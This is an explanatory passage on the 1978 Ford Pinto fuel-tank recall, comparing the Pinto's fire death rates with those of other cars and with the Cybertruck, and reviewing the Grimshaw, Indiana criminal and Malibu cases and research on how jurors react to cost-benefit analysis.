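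Lee and Ermann objected that most small cars of the 1970s could not have withstood such a test either, and that the AMC Gremlin was probably less safe than the Pinto. Strickland's group held the Vega to the same severe standard as the Pinto, yet NHTSA did not make General Motors recall it. The makers of the other small cars successfully defended them as acceptable risks. When Lee and Ermann asked why only Ford had to recall its cars, Strickland compared Ford to a shoplifter, who is not excused because his friends got away with it.

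The analogy is a fair answer to the comparison with rival cars that had persuaded Ford's recall staff in 1974, but it also implies that NHTSA should have pursued the rival cars, which it didn't do. An agency with few engineers has to start somewhere, and NHTSA had more than enough reports about the Pinto to justify starting there. But the reports were a poor guide to which car was worst, because they had come in partly after a magazine asked its readers to send them.

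The choice of 35 miles per hour also weakened NHTSA's case, because the Insurance Institute's 1973 crashes had shown rival tanks failing at speeds not much higher. The more serious charge was that the Pinto failed at lower speeds than its rivals, and the best evidence for that was Ford's own early tests at around 20 miles per hour. Dowie wrote that Ford had crashed Pintos more than 40 times, and that the tank ruptured in every test above 25 miles per hour unless engineers had modified the car. He added that Ford officials had denied under oath that the company had tested the Pinto at all.

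### The finding and Ford's reply

On May 8, 1978, NHTSA sent Ford its initial determination that the fuel tanks and filler necks of 1971 to 1976 Pintos were liable to fail in rear-end collisions, and that the leaking fuel could catch fire. The finding also covered the 1975 and 1976 Mercury Bobcat, a Pinto sold under another name. NHTSA reasoned that the two cars would behave the same way in a crash because their tanks and structures were identical, and it did not rely on a separate list of Bobcat victims. The finding excluded station wagons, which were nearly ten inches longer.

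NHTSA scheduled a public hearing for June 14. Nader (1978), in *Analyzing the Corporate Way of Dealing with Public Safety (Ford/Firestone)*, wrote that Ford intended to contest the finding there. Ford had ample grounds, because NHTSA had not compared the Pinto with other cars or determined who would have survived without a fire. If Ford had lost, it could have gone to court, where the government would have had to prove the defect anew. Contesting the finding could have delayed a recall for months, and perhaps for more than a year.

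Instead Ford negotiated with the agency and announced a recall on June 9, five days before the hearing. Two days later CBS broadcast a *60 Minutes* report called "Is Your Car Safe?" Herbert Misch, Ford's vice president for safety engineering, said that the company did not agree that the cars posed an unreasonable risk and was offering the repair to "end public concern" about them. Ford similarly told its dealers that bad publicity had worried customers.

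Ford conceded little in its formal defect report of June 15, which NHTSA (2011) later placed in the file of another fire investigation. Federal rules required a manufacturer to list the main events that had led to the finding of a defect, but Ford wrote that these were "presumably contained in the NHTSA file." Ford never admitted a defect, and because there was no hearing, nobody tested NHTSA's evidence in the forum Congress had set up to do so.

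### The repair

Dealers replaced the fuel filler pipe with a longer one and fitted a better seal where it entered the tank, so the pipe was less likely to pull out. They put a polyethylene shield between the tank and the axle to keep the bolts on the differential housing from piercing the tank. They also changed the filler cap and strengthened the mounting straps. The job took less than an hour.

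These parts dealt with the two failures that Ford's engineers had seen in their first tests. Dowie reported that a one-dollar, one-pound plastic baffle in the same position as the shield had kept the tank intact in one preproduction test. Nader said that until the recall, owners of older Pintos could buy the 1977 model's shield from a dealer and pay $20 to $25 to have it installed.

Repairing the cars after they were sold cost much more than building them differently would have. Ford's service bulletin lists several versions of the repair kit at $23.78. At that price, parts for 1.4 million cars would total about $33 million before labor, although Ford's own cost was presumably lower than the list price.

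The repair did not make the old cars as safe as new ones. Ford's letter to owners acknowledged that the modified cars would not meet the federal standard as the 1977 models did, but promised that they would be much less likely to leak fuel in low to moderate speed crashes. The kit added no crush space or side rails, so the back of the car would still fold up as before.

### The wait for parts

Owners could not get the repair until about three months after the announcement. Ford planned to begin shipping kits to dealers on September 6, starting with parts for the 1971 to 1974 cars, and asked owners to contact a dealer on or after September 11. It expected to notify owners of 1975 and 1976 cars in early October. Many of the cars had changed hands, so Ford had to find the current owners, and it had to match state registration records with postal codes to tell each dealer which Pintos were nearby.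 It is uncertain when the first letters went out. Auto Recalls for Consumers' *1974 FORD PINTO Recall*, which reproduces NHTSA's recall data, lists August 22 as the date of notification, while the Center for Auto Safety puts the mailing in September.

Ford announced the recall on June 9, before it had the parts to repair the cars. According to the Center for Auto Safety, six people died in Pinto fires after rear impacts between that date and the arrival of the parts. Three of them were teenage girls whose deaths in Indiana on August 10 led to a criminal case against Ford. At the rate FARS had recorded, about two deaths would have been expected in that time. With numbers this small, a single crash that kills three people can account for most of the difference, and by then the Pinto was so notorious that a fire was unlikely to go unreported. The six deaths therefore don't show that the car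 had become more dangerous, and it isn't known how many of them the new parts would have prevented.

### Why the size of the recall varies

Accounts of the recall's size range from 1.4 million to 2.2 million vehicles. The lowest figure is Ford's provisional estimate, in its June 15 report, of how many affected Pintos and Bobcats were still in use in the United States. The most common figure, about 1.5 million Pintos, comes from the recall announcement, and some accounts add the announcement's 30,000 Bobcats.

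Nader wrote in a column before the recall that the May finding covered 1.9 million Pintos and 30,000 Bobcats. These are probably the numbers built, including cars since scrapped or wrecked. The Center for Auto Safety gives two figures on the same page, 1.5 million for the recall and 2.2 million for the vehicles awaiting repair. Ford built nearly 2.4 million Pintos for the model years 1971 to 1976, including station wagons, so the 2.2 million may include some cars that were never recalled.

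Dividing the 27 deaths by 1.4 million cars gives 19 deaths per million, while dividing by 2.2 million gives 12. Neither count properly measures exposure, because the deaths happened over seven years in which the number of Pintos on the road kept changing.

### The same number of deaths without a recall

Lee and Ermann compared the fires with another Ford problem that received far less attention. They cited a count, published in 1988, of 27 deaths involving Pintos and 180 involving other Ford vehicles that were attributed to a transmission fault. The transmission could fail to lock when the driver moved the lever to what seemed to be Park. If the engine was still running, the vehicle could then slip into reverse and run over someone standing behind it, often the driver.

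In June 1980 NHTSA issued an initial determination that the transmissions were defective. By then it had received some 23,000 complaints and knew of 98 deaths, more than three times as many as in its Pinto report. (The count of 207 evidently includes later cases or draws on other sources.) In the last days of 1980 the Transportation Department settled with Ford, which did not have to repair any transmissions but agreed to mail warning labels to the owners of about 23 million vehicles. The labels reminded drivers to make sure the lever was in Park, set the brake and turn off the engine. The Center for Auto Safety sued to overturn the settlement and lost.

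The number of deaths can't explain why the Pinto case ended in a recall and the transmission case in a warning sticker. Cost is a more likely reason, since the transmission fault affected more than ten times as many vehicles and Ford lost about $1.5 billion in 1980. Ford also had a repair ready for the Pinto. It was already fitting a shield and a longer filler pipe to new cars, and a mechanic could install them in under an hour. There was no agreed repair for the transmissions, and Ford blamed drivers for not shifting fully into Park. This was a weak legal defense, because under *Wheels* a manufacturer has to allow for carelessness that it can foresee, but it made a warning look like a reasonable response.

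The Pinto was also easier to present to the public as a defect. A film of a car bursting into flames needs little explanation, and Dowie had supplied a motive. A person run over by an empty car in a driveway looked like the victim of a mistake, much as Pinto drivers had looked to Ford's recall office in 1973. The settlement also came three weeks before a new administration took office, so officials who insisted on a recall would have had to leave the fight to their successors.

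## The Pinto's death rate compared with other cars

NHTSA found the Pinto defective without comparing its record with that of any other car. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the comparison thirteen years later in a Rutgers Law Review article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). He concluded that the Pinto was a fairly typical small car, not the "firetrap" people remembered, although it did somewhat worse than its rivals in the kind of crash that led to the recall. John Danley reexamined Schwartz's figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on legal and moral blame.

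### From all deaths to rear-end fires

Schwartz's figures begin with deaths of every kind and narrow to deaths in rear-end fires.

| Measure | Pinto | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths per million cars, 1975 | just under 300 | 327 (subcompact average) |
| All deaths per million cars, 1976 | about 322 | 338 (subcompact average) |
| Fatal crashes with any fire, per million cars a year | 7.0 | 7.3 (small cars), 6.8 (all vehicles) |
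| Share of the national total, 1975–76 | 1.9% of fatal crashes with fire | 1.9% of cars on the road |
| Deaths in rear-end fires, per million cars a year, 1975–80 | 2.74 | 2.24 (other small cars) |

Schwartz used FARS data and vehicle registrations to calculate the rates for all deaths. Danley put the Pinto's rate 8.7 percent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. The rates for the Volkswagen Beetle and the Datsun 1200/210 were so much higher that Danley wondered why nobody had written "VW Madness." Two American-built rivals had slightly lower rates than the Pinto in 1975.

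According to a trial exhibit, the Pinto's rate of fatal crashes involving any fire matched the Chevrolet Vega's. It was lower than the rates for the Volkswagen and Datsun models and higher than those for the Toyota and the Dodge Colt. Schwartz writes that nobody contested Ford's fire statistics at trial and that prosecutors in the Indiana criminal case later confirmed them. Ford had an incentive to find a favorable comparison, but its own analysis of rear-end fires still put the Pinto's rate 22 percent above that of other small cars.

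Danley's note gives the rear-end rates as deaths "per million miles," which must be a misprint for deaths per million cars in operation. At 2.74 deaths per million miles, rear-end fires alone would have killed Pinto occupants at about 250 times the rate at which Americans died in all road crashes in 2025. FARS data support the per-car reading, since the 17 such deaths recorded between January 1975 and mid-1977, spread over the Pintos Ford had built by then, come to about 3 per million cars a year. WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* made a related mistake by presenting Schwartz's rates per million cars as the number of deaths each year. With about 2 million Pintos on the road, the yearly total for all causes was closer to 600.

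Danley considered the all-deaths comparison the most reliable of the four because it involved the largest numbers. It is reliable, but it can't show much about a fuel tank, because only about 4 percent of fatal crashes in the 1970s involved a fire, and only about 15 percent of those fire crashes were rear-end collisions. If the Pinto's rear-end fire deaths had doubled, its overall death rate would have risen by less than 1 percent. A buyer choosing between a Pinto and a Beetle could use the measure to compare the overall risk of dying in each, but NHTSA was asking whether one part of the Pinto exposed people to a risk that Ford could have removed.

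The rate for all fires has a milder version of the same problem, because most car fires do not start with a rear-end collision. A car could do well in frontal fires and badly in rear-end fires, and still have an average rate overall. Small cars in general may have had a similar pattern. The Pinto's rate of rear-end fire deaths was 39 percent of its rate of fatal fire crashes, and the figure for other small cars was 31 percent. Among cars of all sizes, rear-end collisions made up 15 percent of fatal fire crashes. The first two percentages compare deaths with crashes, and some crashes killed several people, so they overstate the difference. Still, they suggest that small cars as a class were vulnerable from behind, and that comparing the Pinto with other small cars held it to a low standard.

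### The size of the gap

The difference between 2.74 and 2.24 is half a death per million cars a year. With about 2 million Pintos on the road in the mid-1970s, that is one extra death a year. For 1.4 million cars, the lowest estimate of the recall's size, it is 0.7.

If the average recalled Pinto had six more years of use, the gap would account for about four deaths over the remaining life of all the recalled cars. The repair parts had a total list price of roughly $33 million, or about $8 million for each of those four deaths, at a time when NHTSA valued a life at about $200,000. But the repair could also have saved people who would have died in a fire even in a typical small car. If it had prevented every rear-end fire death in the recalled Pintos, it would have saved about 23 people, at $1.4 million each.

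By 1970s standards, the recall would have failed the kind of cost-benefit test that NHTSA applies to a new safety standard. At the Transportation Department's 2024 value of $13.7 million per life, and with the price of parts in 2024 dollars, the repair would have been worth its cost if it prevented about half of the 23 deaths. Both calculations leave out labor, nonfatal burns and burned cars.

### How solid the gap is

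The gap of one death a year is based on a small number of deaths. Ford's production figures imply that Pintos spent around 15 million vehicle-years on the road from 1975 to 1980, so a rate of 2.74 deaths per million cars a year means roughly 41 deaths. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly produce that count by chance, runs from about 2.0 to 3.7. Because this range includes the 2.24 rate for other small cars, the Pinto's true rate could have been no higher than theirs or more than 50 percent higher.

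The comparison group also included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine in the back and its fuel tank in the front. A rear-end collision did not threaten the tank in the same way, so including Beetles lowered the group's average rate of rear-end fire deaths. If Beetles made up 18 percent of the comparison cars and had no such deaths, the remaining cars would have had the same rate as the Pinto. That share is plausible because the Beetle was one of the most common small cars in America. In that case, the Pinto would have been about as dangerous as other small cars with a tank in the rear.

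Other features of the data could have made the Pinto look better than it was. Danley pointed out that the last years of the sample included newer Pintos, which Ford built with the plastic shield. Older Pintos that got the shield in the recall would also have counted toward the rate. Ford had also stiffened the rear in 1973 with lengthwise steel channels called hat sections. Very few Pintos had the shield by mid-1977, so the early FARS years give some idea of the rate without it. That rate, about 3 deaths per million cars, would raise the gap to about 0.8, or one and a half extra deaths a year. However, the interval around the 17 deaths is wide, from 10 to 27. Rival small cars also had to meet Standard 301 from 1977, so the comparison group was improving too.

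FARS records whether a fatal crash involved a fire, but not whether the fire killed the victim. If burns caused 62 percent of the deaths, the share Pai found in a later evaluation for NHTSA, they would account for about 17 of the 27 in the agency's defect report. The same correction applies to other cars, so it need not change the ratio between the Pinto's death rate and theirs. It could even make the Pinto look worse, because if its tank failed at lower speeds, more of its occupants would have survived the impact and then died in the fire.

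### The case that the figures understate the danger

The Center for Auto Safety and the lawyers who sued Ford had reason to think the official counts missed people. Before FARS began in 1975, NHTSA mostly learned of a Pinto fire when someone complained, Ford passed on a report, or a family hired a lawyer, so it could easily miss a fire if the family blamed the other driver. Ford eventually faced about 117 lawsuits over rear-end crashes in Pintos, while NHTSA's report listed 38 incidents. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one crash can produce several suits and many suits came after the report, but the difference shows how much the count depended on who came forward.

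FARS misses some burn deaths because it counts only people who die within 30 days of the crash, and some badly burned patients die later of infection or organ failure. It also depends on the police noting a fire on the crash report.

Counting deaths also leaves out survivors. In NHTSA's report, nearly as many people survived with burns as died. Richard Grimshaw, the boy at the center of the civil case, survived with terrible injuries, so he isn't counted in the Pinto's death rate. If the Pinto caught fire at lower speeds than its rivals, leaving out survivors would have favored Ford, because slower crashes leave more survivors with burns.

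The strongest objection to Schwartz's comparison holds even if no cases were missing and the Pinto's death rate was little or no higher than that of other small cars. People were dying in fires that Ford could have made less likely for a few dollars a car. The shield would have cost $2.35 a car at the factory. Over ten years of use, a million Pintos at the 2.74 rate would have had about 27 rear-end fire deaths. If the shield had prevented half of them, it would have cost about $170,000 per life saved, less than NHTSA's $200,000 figure. That calculation leaves out people who survived with burns.

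Schwartz accepted part of this argument. He saw nothing clearly wrong with holding Ford liable for the rear-end fires that a better tank would have prevented. He objected to the belief that the Pinto was uniquely lethal, and the numbers support him. The blog Automobile and American Life (2016) recommended Schwartz's article after the blogger recalled eleven good years with a 1973 Pinto. One owner's experience proves very little either way. At 2.74 deaths per million cars a year, the chance of a fatal rear-end fire in a given Pinto over eleven years was about 1 in 33,000, so almost every owner would have had a similar story.

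### How many people died

Mother Jones estimated that between 500 and 900 people had died in Pinto fires by 1977. FARS makes it possible to estimate the deaths in the years before it began. Ford's production figures give about 4 million vehicle-years for Pintos from 1971 to 1974 and 5.6 million from January 1975 to mid-1977, ignoring scrapped cars. If people died at the same rate in both periods, the 17 deaths FARS recorded in the second imply about 12 in the first, for a total of 29, close to NHTSA's count of 27. Allowing for chance in the 17, the total could have been from 17 to 47.

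The rate of 7.0 fatal fire crashes per million cars gives another check on Dowie's estimates. It implies that Pintos had about 67 fatal crashes involving any kind of fire up to mid-1977, including head-on collisions and crashes into trees. Even if every one had been a rear-end collision that killed four people, a full car, the total would have been under 270 deaths. Dowie's lower estimate is nearly twice that, and it covered only people who would have escaped serious injury if there had been no fire.

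Undercounting can't explain the figure of 500 either. The official records would have had to miss about sixteen of every seventeen deaths, including in the years when states were reporting every fatal crash to NHTSA. They probably missed a few deaths a year, so the real total may well have been above 27, but it was almost certainly not above 100. Lee and Ermann found that the public nevertheless accepted Dowie's estimate and ignored NHTSA's much smaller count.

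### The Cybertruck comparison

Writers still use the Pinto's death rate to judge new vehicles. In February 2025 the car news site FuelArc calculated that Tesla's Cybertruck, an electric pickup, had 17 times the Pinto's rate of fire deaths. Futurism and other outlets repeated the result. Joe.My.God.'s *Cybertrucks “Deadlier” Than Infamous Pinto* (2025), which reposted a Mother Jones report, gives the figures: five fire deaths among about 34,000 Cybertrucks, or 14.5 per 100,000, against 27 deaths among the 3.17 million Pintos that Ford built, or 0.85 per 100,000.

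The arithmetic is correct, but several of the inputs are doubtful. Tesla had not published its Cybertruck sales, so FuelArc estimated them at 34,438 from news reports and public records, according to ZME Science. Tesla's March 2025 recall of the truck covered 46,096 vehicles built through the end of February. FuelArc's estimate was therefore probably too low, which made the Cybertruck's death rate too high. CleanTechnica (2025) reported 10 Pinto deaths instead of 27, which would have raised the ratio of the Cybertruck's death rate to the Pinto's from 17 to about 46.

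One of the five people who died in Cybertrucks was in a truck that exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. Officials deemed the death a suicide, and it has no bearing on how the truck performs in a crash. Three of the other four died in one crash in Piedmont, California, in November 2024. The police chief thought speed was likely a factor, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla Cybertruck crash leaves 3 dead and 1 seriously injured in California* (2024). The fourth died in a separate crash, so the claim depended on two fatal crashes.

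The Pinto rate counts only deaths in fires after rear impacts up to mid-1977, but divides them by every Pinto built up to 1980. The Cybertruck rate counts deaths in any kind of fire. Neither rate accounts for time on the road, which was up to seven years for the Pintos and only about seven months for the average Cybertruck.

A closer match is the Pinto's rate of fatal crashes with any fire, which was 7.0 per million vehicle-years. If the Cybertrucks in FuelArc's sales figure were sold evenly over the 14 months after Tesla began deliveries, they had accumulated about 20,000 vehicle-years. The table shows how these figures change the comparison.

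| Measure | Cybertruck | Pinto | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire deaths per 100,000 sold, as FuelArc counted them | 14.5 | 0.85 | 17 | 5 to 45 |
| The same, without Las Vegas | 11.6 | 0.85 | 14 | 3 to 39 |
| Fatal fire crashes per million vehicle-years | about 100 | 7.0 | 14 | 2 to 51 |
| The same, using Tesla's recall figure | about 70 | 7.0 | 10 | 1 to 36 |

The intervals for deaths per vehicle sold are too narrow because they count three deaths from one crash as separate events. The intervals for fatal crashes avoid that mistake. Based on Tesla's count of trucks, the Cybertruck's rate in its first 15 months could have been anywhere from barely above the Pinto's to 36 times as high.

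Even the low end of that range gives the Cybertruck a worse record than the Pinto, which deserves some attention because cars in general have become much safer since the 1970s. But the timing of the calculation exaggerates the result. FuelArc published it a few weeks after the Las Vegas explosion and about two months after the Piedmont crash, and a rate calculated just after a cluster of deaths will usually be higher than one calculated on a date chosen in advance. Early buyers of an expensive, very fast truck may also drive differently from the average motorist.

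A fair test would compare the Cybertruck with other new pickups and electric vehicles over the same period, in crashes of similar severity. FuelArc instead compared it with the Pinto, which Ford stopped making in 1980 and whose rate of fatal fire crashes was close to the average for its time. The two fatal Cybertruck crashes also gave no evidence of a faulty part, whereas the Pinto's torn tanks were evidence against the bolts on the axle. Tesla had recalled the truck six times by the day of the Piedmont crash, most recently for an inverter fault that could cut power to the wheels.

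## The Pinto in the civil and criminal courts

Ford avoided a federal hearing by agreeing to the recall, so juries judged the company's handling of the Pinto. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, meant to punish the company on top of compensation for the victim. In March 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide.

### Grimshaw v. Ford

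Lilly Gray's family bought their Pinto new in November 1971. On May 28, 1972, she was driving 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw from Anaheim toward Barstow when the car stalled in the middle lane of Interstate 15. The float in its carburetor had soaked up so much gasoline that it sank, which flooded the engine. One driver swerved around the Pinto, but a 1962 Ford Galaxie hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire at once. Gray died three days later. Grimshaw lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear, and doctors expected him to need another ten years of surgery.

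The Galaxie had been going 50 to 55 miles per hour. The plaintiffs presented evidence that its driver had braked to between 28 and 37 before the impact, although a witness who saw the crash in a rearview mirror thought the car was going faster. Ford argued that the collision would have ruptured any tank. It conceded that it would still have to compensate the victims if the jury blamed the carburetor for the stall. But the claim for punitive damages rested entirely on the fuel system, and Ford could defeat that claim by showing that a car with a better system would also have burned.

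Small differences in speed therefore mattered. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, $15.30 in structural changes would have protected the tank in rear-end collisions at up to 38 miles per hour. Adding a bladder or shield would have raised that to 45, and a tank above the axle would have withstood collisions at 50 or more.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2,841,000 in compensation and Gray's family $659,680. The judge deducted what other defendants had already paid, leaving $2,516,000 and $559,680. He also found the $125 million excessive, at 44 times Grimshaw's compensation, and told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million or face a new trial. The Court of Appeals of California upheld both the finding against Ford and the reduction in 1981. The reduced sum was about a third of one percent of Ford's 1976 profit. (The opinion gives .03 percent, apparently through a misplaced decimal point.)

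The whole $125 million in punitive damages came from the claim of the passenger who lived, because California did not allow punitive damages in a suit by relatives for wrongful death. Gray's estate could have asked for them in a separate claim because she survived for three days, but it never brought one.

The judge excluded the Grush-Saunby memo, which valued a life at $200,000, so it was not the basis for the jury's $125 million award, contrary to what some people say. Harley Copp, Ford's former head of crash testing, could still testify that the company balanced "life and limb" against savings. The jurors also saw the April 1971 financial review that recommended delaying tank protection.

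### The risk-benefit test

About two weeks before the Grimshaw jury began deliberating, the California Supreme Court, in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), clarified what makes a design defective. The case concerned a worker hurt by falling lumber while he was operating a high-lift loader. The court set out two alternative tests:

1. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
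2. A product is also defective if its design caused the injury and the maker cannot prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. The manufacturer, which knows most about the alternatives, bears the burden of proof. Jurors judge the product rather than the company's conduct, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

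The Grimshaw judge instructed the jury only on the consumer-expectation test for design defects. Ford objected on appeal, but its own proposed instruction had omitted the manufacturer's burden of proof and invited jurors to consider whether the Pinto matched the average quality of other cars. The California Court of Appeal held that industry custom is irrelevant to whether a design is defective. Ford's recall staff had relied on the same comparison with other cars in 1974, when it decided not to pursue a Pinto recall.

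### Did the court punish Ford for weighing costs?

Gary Schwartz, the law professor who compared the Pinto's death rate with those of other cars, saw a contradiction here. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, he argued that the risk-benefit test encourages manufacturers to weigh safety against cost, since society gains when they strike the right balance. But many companies hesitate to make such calculations because jurors find them unconscionable.

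Ford was punished for failing to act on what it knew about the Pinto's dangers. California allowed punitive damages for malice, and Ford argued that malice required an intention to injure. The appeal judges held that "conscious disregard" of probable injury to others was enough, meaning that a defendant was aware of the likely consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. Ford knew of the danger from its crash tests and decided to put off cheap repairs, which met this standard. Ford objected that the trial judge had spoken of "possible" results, a standard that almost any design could fail. The appeal judges agreed that "probable" was the better word, but thought the error harmless because the plaintiffs had argued that injuries were virtually certain.

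That reply mostly succeeds on the facts, because the court's extract from the April 1971 review has no estimate of burn deaths, the main consideration in the risk-benefit test. A company that had honestly weighed those deaths against the cost of the Pinto's shield, $2.35 a car, would probably have fitted it.

Schwartz still has a point about the court's language. The judges wrote that Ford had deferred the repairs through a "cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits," as if the analysis were part of the offense. A company also needs evidence of its reasoning to defend a design under the risk-benefit test, but the same documents prove that it knew of the danger, which makes it easier to punish than a company that never studied the risk.

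The judges defended punitive damages as a deterrent, reasoning that without them a manufacturer might find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix the product. Ford had pointed out that the federal penalty for breaking a safety standard was at most $800,000 for a related series of violations, far below the $3.5 million in punitive damages. The judges took this as proof that the official penalties were too weak.

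### Indiana v. Ford

On August 10, 1978, two months after Ford announced the recall, a Chevrolet van hit a 1973 Pinto on U.S. Highway 33 near Elkhart, Indiana. The fire killed Judy Ann Ulrich, 18, her sister Lynn Marie, 16, and their cousin Donna, 18. Michael Cosentino, the local prosecutor, persuaded a grand jury to indict Ford for reckless homicide.

The indictment accused Ford of recklessly designing and building the Pinto, but Indiana's reckless homicide law took effect after Ford had built the car, and the state could not punish earlier conduct. Cosentino therefore had to prove that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars before the crash. Ford's lawyer, James Neal, worried that jurors would judge Ford on the design anyway, according to *Polishing up the Pinto*, so he defended the car as well as the recall.

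Ford's lawyer, James Neal, was a former Watergate prosecutor, and Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on the defense. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had about $20,000 and volunteer help from law professors and students. The maximum fine was $30,000, so Ford was plainly defending its reputation and its position in the civil suits.

*Is Pinto a Criminal?*, an article Epstein published as the trial ended, describes the main disputes. The judge excluded Ford's tests of Pintos built before 1973 because the 1973 model had a different design. Epstein, a law professor, opposed the prosecution but called this ruling "questionable." It deprived Cosentino of much of the evidence that had hurt Ford in California. Neal could tell jurors that well over 90 percent of American cars had their tanks in the same place as the Pinto's.

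The speed of the impact was again crucial. Cosentino claimed that the van was going only 15 miles per hour faster than the Pinto. But Levi Woodard, a hospital orderly, testified that Judy Ulrich told him before she died that they had left the gas cap on the back of the car after filling up, seen it fall off and stopped on the highway to get it. If the Pinto was standing still, the impact speed was the van's full speed, and a sounder tank might have failed too.

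After a two-month trial and several days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Ford. The jurors did not have to give reasons, and they may have doubted that the tank caused the deaths or that Ford had been reckless that summer. The verdict did not establish that the Pinto's design was safe. It also did not protect manufacturers from future prosecution, since Ford had tried and failed to have the indictment dismissed.

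### Epstein's case against the prosecution

Epstein argued that the criminal trial should never have happened. Until the late 1960s, some courts held that carmakers owed no duty to protect people in a collision. The newer civil rules required reasonable precautions, which meant weighing the cost of a safer design against the harm it would prevent. In his view, a company could not be a criminal for doing this, even if it made an honest mistake in the calculation. For criminal liability, he wanted proof that Ford's own officials believed the car was unreasonably dangerous when they sold it.

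Epstein also thought the theory had no natural limit. If Ford was guilty, so were its engineers, and perhaps the federal officials whose standards had allowed the car. The indictment's other count, for creating a substantial risk of injury, would have made every sale of a 1973 Pinto a crime whether or not anyone died. Jurors could also choose their own standard of safety after the fact, so Ford had no fair notice of what was illegal. Epstein preferred civil fines for breaking set standards.

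The objection about notice is serious. The argument about trade-offs is weaker, because it concerns the sale of the car in 1973, and the state had to prove recklessness in 1978. By the day of the crash, Ford had its own test results and the federal finding, and it had announced the recall but not yet written to owners. A warning letter would have required no new parts and no loss of luggage space. But the recall had been national news, and it is hard to say what the Ulrichs would have done differently if they had received a letter.

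Epstein also misstated the Grush-Saunby calculation he was defending, describing a $10 part in 20 million vehicles instead of an $11 part in 12.5 million.

### The Malibu verdict

In July 1999, twenty-one years after Grimshaw, another California jury imposed a much larger penalty on General Motors than Ford had faced. On Christmas Eve 1993, a drunk driver had hit the back of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu in Los Angeles. The gas tank exploded and burned Patricia Anderson, her four children and a neighbor, Jo Tigner, all of whom survived. After a ten-week trial, the jury ordered GM to pay them $4.9 billion, as CNNfn's *GM hit by $4.9B verdict* (1999) reported. Jurors found that GM had acted out of fraud or malice, according to The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999).

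The key exhibit was a June 1973 memo by Ed Ivey, a young GM engineer. According to CNNfn (1999), Ivey estimated that fire deaths cost GM $2.40 a car, less than the cost of fixing the tank. A safer design would have cost $8.59 a car, according to testimony reported by FindLaw.

Ivey assumed that at most 500 people a year died in GM cars that burned, valued each death at $200,000 and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road. The result is the cost per car for a single year. Over ten years of use, the cost would be about $24 per car, so on Ivey's figures an $8.59 fix was worth making if it prevented a little over a third of the deaths. The lawyers presented the memo as a cold calculation, but it was also a mistaken one, because it measured exposure over one year instead of the life of the car.

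As in Grimshaw, the trial judge cut the award sharply.

| | Grimshaw v. Ford | Malibu case |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation set by jury | $2.84 million | $107 million |
| Punitive damages set by jury | $125 million | $4.8 billion |
| Ratio | 44 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Punitive damages after judge's cut | $3.5 million | $1.09 billion |
| Ratio after cut | 1.4 to 1, after deductions from compensation | 10 to 1 |

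GM appealed, maintaining that the Malibu was safe and that the trial was unfair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair*. The parties later settled on undisclosed terms. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Panish (2006), told the Senate that the family would have suffered only minor injuries in a car with a better fuel system.

### How jurors react to cost-benefit analysis

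Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested Schwartz's worry with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They considered cases in which a company had or had not analyzed the risks and costs of a safety measure. Those who learned of an analysis awarded punitive damages more often, even when the analysis was sound. Companies that placed a higher value on life faced larger penalties, apparently because participants used that value as a starting point. If real jurors behave the same way, using a figure higher than $200,000 per life would not have helped Ford.

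Viscusi suggested that jurors compared the small cost of a part with the person who died and ignored how unlikely the accident was. One example was a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over a minivan door latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle to replace, plus $100,000 for tooling. An appeals court later overturned the award.

In further experiments, Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* (2002) found that awards varied with how lawyers might present the analysis, and that model instructions did not lead mock jurors to economically efficient awards. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer errors than jurors.

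These were survey experiments, so participants did not hear months of testimony or deliberate as a jury. Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill, also paid for part of the wider research program on punitive damages. The results are still plausible. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun said that they should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy, though he repeated the mistaken story about the memo.

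Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argued that verdicts like these drove carmakers to stop analyzing risks. The evidence is mostly that later investigators found no risk analyses at GM, but their absence could have other causes. Viscusi wanted the law to protect companies that do these analyses and to base penalties on the value of a statistical life, which was then $9.1 million.

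### Verdicts without a death rate

The Grimshaw jurors had very little information about how often Pintos burned. The judge barred the lawyers from bringing up other Pinto fires without permission. He also excluded a study of Washington State accident records that Ford hoped would show the Pinto was no more likely than other vehicles to injure or kill people by fire. The study covered few Pinto fires, relied on doubtful field reports and mixed early Pintos with later, modified ones.

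Later rulings made it harder for juries to punish a company for its total number of victims. After a 2003 Supreme Court decision on punitive damages, a California court reversed a $290 million award against Ford that it had upheld, FindLaw reported. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Juries may still consider that harm when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Buell-Wilson v. Ford Motor Company*.

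NHTSA must show a significant number of failures, but it does not have to show that anyone at the company knew of them. A civil jury can find a design defective on the evidence of one crash. To award punitive damages, it must also decide what managers knew and what they chose to do, but it does not need a fatality rate. Ford could therefore owe $3.5 million in punitive damages for a car whose record in fatal fires was about average.

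## The Firestone 500 recall of 1978

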